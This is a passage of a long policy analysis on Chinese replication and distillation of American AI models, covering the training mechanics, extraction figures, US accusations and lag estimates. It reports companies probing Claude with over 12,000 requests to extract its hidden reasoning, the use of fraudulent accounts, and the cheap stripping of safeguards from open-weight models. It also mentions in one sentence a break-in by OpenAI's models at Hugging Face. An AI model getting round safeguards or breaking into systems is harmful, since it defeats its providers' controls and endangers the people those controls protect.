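# Is China's Rapid Replication of American AI Models a Net Threat to the United States?

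## What counts as a net threat, and to whom

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai build AI models that can do much of what the leading American models do, usually within months, and often let anyone download them. The leaders are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose newest systems are frontier models, the most capable available at a given time. Economists call the Chinese strategy fast-following, which means reproducing a leader's advances soon after they appear instead of trying to be first. Replication can take any route to similar abilities, including rebuilding published methods, independent engineering and training on the leader's outputs. US security agencies, members of Congress and some American developers regard this replication as a threat to national security and to American leadership in technology. Many other American companies run products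 on the Chinese models and want to keep doing so.

### How developers make, sell and release a model

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and developers train the model by searching for good values for them. In the first stage, pretraining, they run a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code through the model. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that follows had probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and very large when p is close to 0. Over trillions of tokens, the training software repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty. Pretraining a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips weeks or months,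 which is why compute (the computing power for training, testing and running models) matters so much in the dispute.

A pretrained model can continue any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks until it has been through post-training. Developers first train it on examples of good responses written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts (for a programming problem, by running the code), and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A company can improve a model a good deal through post-training alone. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro by keeping the 2.8-trillion-parameter base of the earlier Kimi K3 and mainly adding reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. A rival's model is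 most useful during post-training, because its answers can serve as the example responses. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger one (the teacher) is called distillation.

Developers sell access to most frontier models through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends text to the developer's servers, where the model produces a response, and the customer pays by the token. The weights, which are the model's trained parameters, stay on the developer's machines, so the developer can refuse a customer, log requests or switch the model off. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them. Moonshot first sold Kimi K3.1 Pro through an API, starting on October 23, 2026, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison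 (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Within two weeks, the company had put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Open weights let a company build its own product on another developer's model. In March 2026, the American coding company Cursor launched Composer 2, which it had built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. A Cursor co-founder confirmed this only after developers noticed the Chinese model's name in the software's responses. Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into the Chinese model, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). Open weights also let users remove a model's safeguards, the training and filters that stop it from helping with harmful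 tasks. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) put the cost of removing them from a recent Z.ai model at a few thousand dollars of compute.

### From DeepSeek R1 to December 2026

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned step by step and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model. DeepSeek had said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost $5.6 million, and investors began to doubt that AI would need as many expensive chips as they had assumed. On January 27 Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Within days OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models.

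The charges grew more specific in 2026. On February 23, the Fudan University scholars recount, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. In April, the White House issued a memorandum against "adversarial distillation". Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on July 16, according to ifeng's *致信总统表达立场，坚持要用中国模型，美初创企业反对搞涉中国AI禁令* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model was close enough to the American frontier to unsettle Silicon Valley. Within a week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions, the White House science adviser had accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model, and the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models.

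On September 8, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that distillation was a neutral technique used worldwide, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on the accusation. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a story for the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) added that the agencies had offered no evidence. The advisory does list the American models that several of the companies allegedly used.

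By early December, the United States had no general ban on Chinese models. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign firms that Americans may supply only under license. Z.ai was already on it, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that as of mid-October the government had listed no firm over distillation. Officials were discussing a milder step, which would require US companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI (Reuters, 2026, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). This would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The government focused mostly on restricting China's access to computing power. A November 19 rule imposes license requirements aimed at Chinese use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. On December 4, *US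 Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip-control bills to the annual defense bill.

### Who holds which position

The argument that replication harms the United States comes mainly from the security agencies and Congress. The three agencies say that distillation cuts Chinese companies' costs and development times and threatens American technological leadership. The chairmen of the two House committees compare the models with Huawei's telecom equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. Senator Cotton's office is more concerned with influence. It argues that the United States can set standards and create dependencies when foreign customers build on American models, and that "good enough" Chinese models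 take away that opportunity. Among developers, Anthropic, which sells closed models that Kimi undercuts, has pressed hardest. In July it blamed unauthorized distillation for the narrowing gap and asked for tighter export controls, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

Others hold that replication mainly speeds diffusion, the spread of a technology's use across firms, institutions and countries, and that Americans benefit along with everyone else. Their best-known text is Microsoft's open letter of July 24, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which has 235 corporate signatories by the count in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories want the country to measure its leadership by how far AI reaches into factories, hospitals and farms rather than by one frontier model. The letter never mentions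 China, however, so signing it does not necessarily imply support for Chinese open weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did support Chinese open models, as did nearly 200 startups that wrote to President Trump opposing a ban. Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) points out that these supporters also have interests at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run, and companies without their own models want cheap ones to build on.

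A middle position objects to fraud but not to replication. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) proposes that Washington sanction unauthorized extraction but leave distillation itself alone. Unauthorized extraction means collecting a model's outputs for training through false accounts or other breaches of the provider's rules. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn outputs into training data. Others agree with at least part of this. The letter's signatories accept targeted legal action against unlawful extraction, the agencies call distillation legitimate in itself, and Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights. But the distinction between fraud and replication doesn't settle how much damage replication does. A Chinese model built without fraud would take just as many customers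 from OpenAI and be just as useful to a Chinese army unit or a criminal.

### Six interests

The United States is made up of groups with different interests. A change that costs one group money may save another money, and some of the stakes are not financial.

| Interest | Who holds it | How replication could damage it | How replication could serve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' income | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their investors | Customers leave for cheaper models, and less money remains for the next one | American developers can study and build on what Chinese ones publish |
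| Users' savings | Businesses, startups, universities | Switching back is expensive if Chinese suppliers tighten their terms | Lower prices, and a copy that the user controls |
| Military advantage | The armed forces and allies | Chinese forces get capable models sooner | Little, beyond the chance to inspect models a rival may use |
| Security | Operators of networks, the public | Attackers use models without safeguards, and adopted models may hide flaws | Defenders get capable models as well |
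| Influence abroad | The government, exporters | Other countries build on Chinese models and standards | More demand for American chips and cloud services |
| Time for safety work | Everyone whom a failure of advanced AI would harm | A close rival leaves the leader less room to slow down | Outside researchers can examine open models |

Time for safety work is the least familiar of the six. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) argues that stopping distillation would give the United States more time to develop its models safely, and cites the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face in July 2026 as a reason to want that time. The argument holds only if developers with a longer lead would use it for safety work rather than to go faster.

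When the interests are financial, it is at least possible to calculate a net figure. Suppose an American firm pays $20,000 a month for output from Claude Opus 5.5, then moves the work to Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price. The firm saves $10,000. Anthropic loses $20,000 in revenue but no longer has to run the model for this customer. If that had cost it $8,000, it is $12,000 worse off. Americans as a whole lose $2,000, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, takes in $10,000. Suppose instead that the firm pays the same $10,000 to rent the downloaded model from an American cloud company, where the license allows it. If the cloud company also spends $8,000 running the model, it makes $2,000, and Americans as a whole break even. If the firm could never have afforded Claude, Anthropic loses nothing and the country comes out ahead.

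No such sum exists for a somewhat higher chance of a serious cyberattack, or for a Chinese military that plans a little better. People who agree on every fact can still disagree on the total because they weigh these things differently. Some officials count only relative gains, meaning how much more one country obtains than its rival. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," Bessent said in September, as Chen and Li quote him. On that view, the money an American startup saves matters very little.

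### Compared with what

To judge whether replication is a net threat, we also need a baseline, the alternative situation with which we compare its effects. People use three different baselines but rarely say which one they mean.

The simplest baseline is a world with no capable Chinese models. Compared with that world, every lost sale and every Chinese military use counts fully as a harm, and every dollar saved counts fully as a benefit. Users would lose a lot without these models. The two House committees found that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands, and the press release on their findings, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), describes a choice between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. According to The Next Web, the startups also warned that a ban would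 put hundreds of them out of business, though they have an interest in preventing one. But a ban would not bring about this baseline. As ifeng reports, the startups' letter points out that forbidding Americans to download the models does not stop the models from spreading. A ban would deal with Chinese software inside American systems, but foreign customers, criminals and the Chinese army would keep the models, and American users would give up the savings.

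Another baseline is a world where Chinese models are equally good but closed. The Chinese state would presumably have the same access to them as now, so this comparison excludes its military gains and isolates the effect of publishing the weights. Without the weights, Cursor could not have built Composer 2, and attackers could not strip the safeguards from their own copies. American customers could still buy cheap access through an API, but their data would go to the supplier's servers and the supplier could cut them off, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded model. Open weights therefore make the buyer less dependent on the supplier, at least until the buyer needs the next version. There is sharper disagreement about security. The signatories of the Microsoft letter expect open models to strengthen defenders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the opposite is at least as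 likely, and Anthropic gives the example of biology, where making a virus could take far less time than protecting a population against it. This baseline may not stay hypothetical, since the House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

The third baseline is a China that innovates independently. If its developers would have reached the same level anyway, copying has changed only the date and the cost. If distillation brings a model forward from September to June, for example, it is responsible for only three months of military use and lost sales. How many months it saves is the most contested fact in the dispute. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official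 told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Fedasiuk expects that stopping it would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress, and the little direct evidence fits his view best. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai missed a November release date for its next flagship model partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. This is one anonymous source describing one late model, but the delay suggests that Z.ai relies on distillation to some extent, and its release of a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same month suggests that it has other ways to make progress.

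Against this baseline, replication could even work in America's favor. AsiaOne reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, whose own project trained a Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's o1, cautioned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. The Fudan University scholars expect American restrictions to push Chinese companies toward more fundamental innovation. If they are right, the United States can stay ahead more easily while Chinese companies are copying than after they have been forced to stop.

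## How Chinese developers reproduce American capabilities

What a Chinese developer would lose without access to American models depends on how it reached its present level. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the AI research group Epoch AI, compares three ways companies with less compute can keep up: copying the leaders' methods, training on the leaders' outputs, and inventing better methods. Most companies use all three, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

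### Rebuilding known methods

A good deal of what a leading developer knows reaches its rivals without any extraction. Researchers publish, gossip and change employers, and rivals sometimes start work on a method just because they hear that it works. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model that worked through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI disclosed little about how it had trained it. Within months several other developers had reasoning models, including DeepSeek with R1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. Epoch also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

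The imitator mostly avoids dead ends. Once o1 existed, DeepSeek knew that heavy spending on reinforcement learning could be worthwhile, though it still had to find the tasks, scoring rules and settings that made it work. But MiniMax and Zhipu (the Chinese name of Z.ai) still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not spared them the research. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. American developers can also read Chinese papers and analyze Chinese open-weight models, so this route helps both sides.

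### Distillation

In its classic form, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, distillation trains the student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. Write T(v) for the probability that the teacher gives to token v at some point in a text, and S(v) for the probability that the student gives it. The training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce

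−Σ T(v) log S(v),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is smallest when S equals T. Suppose the text so far is "The bridge is", and the teacher gives "old" a probability of 0.7, "long" 0.2 and "closed" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The penalty is 0.89 (using natural logarithms), and it would fall to 0.80 if the student agreed exactly with the teacher. At every position, the student learns about all the words the teacher considered, including the unlikely ones.

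An API customer cannot do this, because the provider returns text without the full probabilities behind it. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open American model Olmo 3, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and says that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what developers now call distillation. The student simply trains on the teacher's answers. For a prompt x and an answer consisting of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the software increases

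log S(y₁ … yₙ | x) = Σ log S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which is the log-probability that the student would have written the same answer. Apart from the prompt, this is the pretraining penalty with its sign reversed, applied to text from a better source. In the bridge example the student now sees only the word that the teacher happened to pick. If that was "old", the penalty is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and the student learns nothing about "long" or "closed". Over a very large number of answers the average works out the same as in the classic form, since "old" turns up seven times in ten. So the API route leads to the same place, as long as the provider returns the teacher's answers unaltered, but it takes more data to get there.

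A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and these steps are the most valuable part of its output for training another model. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. Google stopped showing users the reasoning of its Gemini models, probably for this reason, and Anthropic has Claude return a summary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that several Chinese companies found ways to make Claude reveal the full text anyway. One of them tried more than 12,000 different requests, most of which failed, and then used the successful ones at scale.

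A teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, using a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. This is useful for work that no program can check, such as a legal summary. Anthropic's February disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), describes DeepSeek using Claude in this way. Z.ai had Claude score and filter training data, clean up reasoning that Z.ai had already collected, and write new tasks. Lambert thinks that most distillation consists of such processing, which turns a lot of a strong model's output into a small amount of good training text.

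### Why the student still needs its own attempts

In reinforcement learning, the student writes a group of answers to each prompt, the grader gives each one a score r, and the software moves the weights in the direction

average of (r − r̄) ∇ log S(y | x),

where r̄ is the average score of the group and ∇ log S(y | x) is the change in the weights that would make answer y more likely. If two of eight attempts at a programming problem pass, the average score is 0.25. The software then makes the two successes more likely, with a strength of 0.75 each, and the six failures less likely, with a strength of 0.25 each. In simplified form, this is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that DeepSeek devised.

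Reinforcement learning has to average over answers that the student would write itself. A teacher's perfect solution contains none of the student's habitual mistakes, so training on it does little to remove them. In theory, the student can learn from a teacher's answers if each is weighted by the student's probability of writing it divided by the teacher's. But the API does not supply the teacher's probabilities, and for long answers the ratio is close to zero. If the student gives each token 90% of the probability that the teacher gave it, the ratio for a 1,000-token answer is about 10⁻⁴⁶. The student therefore has to generate its own attempts, even if a teacher grades them. According to Interconnects, generating attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

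Teacher data can get reinforcement learning started. If a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 tries, a group of 64 attempts has a 0.6% chance of containing even one success, and the model learns nothing from a group of 64 failures. If training on a teacher's solutions raises the success rate to one in 20, then 96% of groups will contain a success. Beren Millidge (2026), a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, calls this a cold start and says that distilled data mostly serves this purpose, while the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. He adds that developers can do without distilled data. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone, although this was less efficient and the results were a little odd. A developer can also sample many answers from its own model, keep the correct ones and train on those, though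 this takes some compute.

### Original engineering

Chinese developers could not have copied some of their models' strengths through an API. Claude's answers don't reveal its architecture, and architecture is where Chinese developers have been most inventive. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already read, which cuts the memory needed to run it. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it divides much of the network into specialized parts, called experts, and runs only a few at a time. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites technical commentary that attributes R1's low cost to this design, heavy use of reinforcement learning, and the ingenuity that American chip controls forced on DeepSeek's engineers.

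Moonshot took the idea further. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a study of model architectures, Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, so 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active. That is under 4%, compared with 5.5% in R1. The study also finds that K3 keeps the basic structure of an earlier Moonshot design with one fifty-eighth as many parameters, and adds connections that let later layers draw directly on earlier ones. Moonshot had to make this design train stably at a size few companies have attempted.

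Epoch AI doubts that scarcity makes Chinese developers better inventors than their richer rivals. A company with little compute has more reason to try risky ideas that save compute, but a company with a lot can run more experiments, and some innovations help more at larger scale. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Modern language models, the laws relating scale to performance and the first reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Lambert similarly considers the Chinese companies slightly more efficient at best. Original engineering explains how they can train and run large models cheaply, but neither he nor Epoch AI thinks it could have closed the gap by itself.

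### How much text the companies took

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts, broken down by company. A letter dated June 10, described in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, followed the February disclosure, and much larger figures followed in September.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude (at least) | Period | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
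| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not given | February |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not given | February |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Not given | February |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5 | June |
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | September |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | September |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | September |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | September |
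| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | September |

The rows cannot be added together because Alibaba's two periods overlap. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that such figures are the provider's allegations and have not been independently verified. The table's figures also leave out other American providers. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's restrictions too.

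Lambert converted the February figures into tokens to judge what they mean for training. Moonshot and MiniMax together account for 16.4 million exchanges. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a total of about 150 to 400 billion. The team behind Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for the stage where a model learns from example answers, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would have been reasonable. This much data could therefore, in his words, "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

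The result depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. Long exchanges are plausible for coding agents, which read whole files and write programs. But a short question and answer might take only 1,000 tokens, and 16.4 million exchanges of that length would total about 16 billion tokens. Applying Lambert's assumption to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges gives 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, far more than anyone would need for example answers. Either the exchanges were shorter or much of the traffic served other purposes. Anthropic reports that Alibaba's staff also used Claude to help build infrastructure and design model architectures.

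People who think the alarm is overstated often cite the number of exchanges attributed to DeepSeek, which is 150,000. Lambert called this "only scratching the surface" and expected a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. On his own assumption, the exchanges contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion are enough to distill R1 into a smaller model, so the amount is not obviously trivial. The content of the exchanges supports his view better than their number does, because DeepSeek spread them over reasoning, grading experiments and harmless-sounding replies to politically sensitive questions.

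The argument is also out of date. According to the September figure, DeepSeek generated 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. It is not clear how many of these went into training, because Anthropic says that DeepSeek was also secretly passing some of its own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot is accused of doing the same with almost 300,000 requests over ten days and showing its customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. Moonshot declined to comment. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) observes that, if the charge is true, some users who thought they were judging Kimi were partly judging Claude. Testing the downloaded weights avoids this problem.

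### Can copying make up for a tenth of the compute?

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI asks whether each of the routes could offset that gap. A technique that doubles everyone's training efficiency leaves the gap unchanged, so a method can offset it only by helping the poorer company more than the richer one. Original research fails this test and probably favors the richer company. Rebuilding known methods helps the poorer company a little, but the richer company can also rebuild methods the poorer one develops. Distillation helps the poorer company more, since the leader has no stronger outside model to learn from.

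It is uncertain how much distillation improves a model. DeepSeek tested it by training several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on answers from its own model, R1. Epoch AI compares the trained models' scores on AIME (a difficult math competition for high-school students), MATH (easier competition problems), and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
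|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student comes within five points of its teacher on MATH but trails by 24 on AIME. A developer who published only the MATH score could claim to have copied the teacher at a fraction of its size, but the claim would fail on harder tests. The compute savings also depend on the test. Epoch AI estimates that reaching a given GPQA score takes several times less pretraining compute, while reaching a given MATH score takes multiple orders of magnitude less. The experiment also gave the students an advantage they would not have in practice, because DeepSeek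 could train them on R1's full reasoning.

Evidence on broader ability is thinner. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a factor of six there. OpenAI distills its larger models into "mini" models, which seem to have several times fewer parameters and do only slightly worse on many tests, though they recall fewer facts. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. If distillation is worth a factor of four, for example, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform like one with 40%. That would be a large benefit, but the company would still need its own reinforcement learning, and the leader could keep its best models away from outsiders.

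### Core of the strategy, or one factor

The NSA, CISA and FBI go much further in their September advisory, which cites "the sheer scale of these campaigns and their sophistication" as its reason for calling distillation the core of Chinese development. Scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it is weak evidence of how much the data improved their models. Still, at its peak Alibaba was making nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 false accounts, which suggests the data was of some use. Anthropic also says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It has not published the results, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

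The best argument against the agencies is that a developer can replace the teacher model. Western companies pay data firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge calls this distilling from humans and sees no reason why Chinese companies could not hire Chinese experts to do the same. Like his own company, they prefer Claude because it is cheaper and less trouble. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Teams building open reasoning models have had trouble switching to newer teachers, and a smaller model sometimes works better. Open-weight models are also now good enough to teach others, which would make losing Claude less damaging. He also expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning takes up more of post-training. Both men depend on synthetic data to build models,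 so they aren't neutral either, but they explain step by step why the effect should be limited, while the agencies give no such explanation for the opposite view.

Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use, as AsiaOne reports. The research projects were modest. For the Shanghai Jiao Tong University project on Qwen, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents, then trained a smaller model to do the same. A former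 Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then train on it repeatedly. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to bring cheap AI into factories, but do not tell anyone to use American models. The review shows that the practice is widespread and largely open, but not how much of a flagship model's ability comes from it.

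#### The DeepSeek dates

The agencies' claims about DeepSeek conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies name twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, the Gemini 2.5 previews in the spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek could not have used any of these to train the original V3 or R1. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and probably the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" existed in time.

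A more charitable reading is that the list covers later versions of both models, which DeepSeek kept updating under the same names. It released a new V3 in March 2025, a new R1 in May and further versions of V3 later in the year. Claude 3.7 could have helped with the May version of R1, and GPT-5 with the last versions of V3. On this reading, though, most of the list has no bearing on the January 2025 release of R1 that alarmed Washington. The obvious teacher for that model was o1, whose hidden reasoning OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting, but o1 is missing from the list. DeepSeek may well have distilled o1, but the advisory offers no evidence of it.

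The agencies have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. But the data would add little to the figure, since 4 billion tokens at $10 per million cost $40,000. The figure's more important omissions are the research that DeepSeek did not have to do and its own failed experiments.

#### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

In the most prominent accusation, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had copied Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model, to build Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that he presented no evidence that K3 had been trained on Fable's outputs, and that researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible. The three agencies repeated the charge in September, saying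 that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data to train K3.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). His post doesn't mention that Anthropic had first released Fable on June 9 (Willison, 2026). Three days later the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1 (Anthropic, 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5*). Fable was therefore available for about 18 days in the five weeks before K3's release on July 16.

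That is far too short to have shaped K3's pretraining, which must have begun well before. But collecting data takes very little time. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges from May to July average 250,000 a day, and at that rate it could have gathered a million answers from Fable in four days. A million is about the usual number of prompts at the example-answer stage. However, that stage comes near the start of post-training, with months of filtering and reinforcement learning still to do, so Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot might have added a small, late round of training on Fable's answers. The agencies' sentence would then be literally true, but Fable would still not be the source of K3's abilities.

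Anthropic's own account also fits badly with the charge. Two days after the advisory, it reported that only one of its distillation cases had involved Fable. In that case, Z.ai wanted the model's cybersecurity skills but gave up when the safeguards got in the way. In Moonshot's case, Anthropic says the great majority of the forwarded requests went to Opus, its next most capable line. Months of access to Opus could still have helped K3, and later models, such as October's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had more time to learn from Fable too.

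### How to measure the contribution

None of this evidence isolates the effect of distillation, but an experiment could. A developer would make several copies of one pretrained model. One copy would train on example answers from Claude, another on answers from an open-weight model, and a third on the model's own correct answers. A fourth could learn from human experts, with the same budget. All the copies would then go through identical reinforcement learning, with the same tasks and compute, and researchers would test them on new problems before and after. If the copy taught by Claude started well ahead but the others caught up, distillation would have served only as a cold start. If it stayed ahead, the researchers could keep training the other copies until they matched it. The extra compute and time would measure the benefit of access to Claude, including how many months it saves.

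The models would have to be large, because results from small students may not carry over to a model the size of K3. Each copy would also need its own expensive run of reinforcement learning. Chinese developers could do this most easily but have little reason to publish the results. An American developer could run the same test by distilling its own frontier model into a weaker base. Anthropic appears to have done part of this already, and could publish how the gains grow with the number of exchanges.

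Outsiders have tried to detect distillation in finished models. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou et al., 2025) tested whether models give contradictory accounts of their own identity, such as claiming to be another company's product, and measured how closely different models' answers resemble one another. Most well-known models, closed and open, showed a high degree of distillation, except Claude, Gemini and Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Models that had only been pretrained showed more of it than finished ones, which suggests that some of the resemblance comes from AI-written text on the web rather than from deliberate extraction. Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that one model had learned from another, not how good it would have become otherwise.

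## How far behind Chinese models are, and how the gap is measured

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated but put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). An online chart, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, put the same model 2.2 months behind. Both figures are estimates of the lag, the time between a leading model reaching a level of ability and a follower reaching it. The way evaluators convert test results into months helps explain why the estimates differ so much.

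### Putting many tests on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. The best models soon solve nearly every task in a benchmark, so no single benchmark can measure progress at the frontier for long. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, which makes their scores hard to compare. Evaluators therefore use item response theory, which educational testing researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

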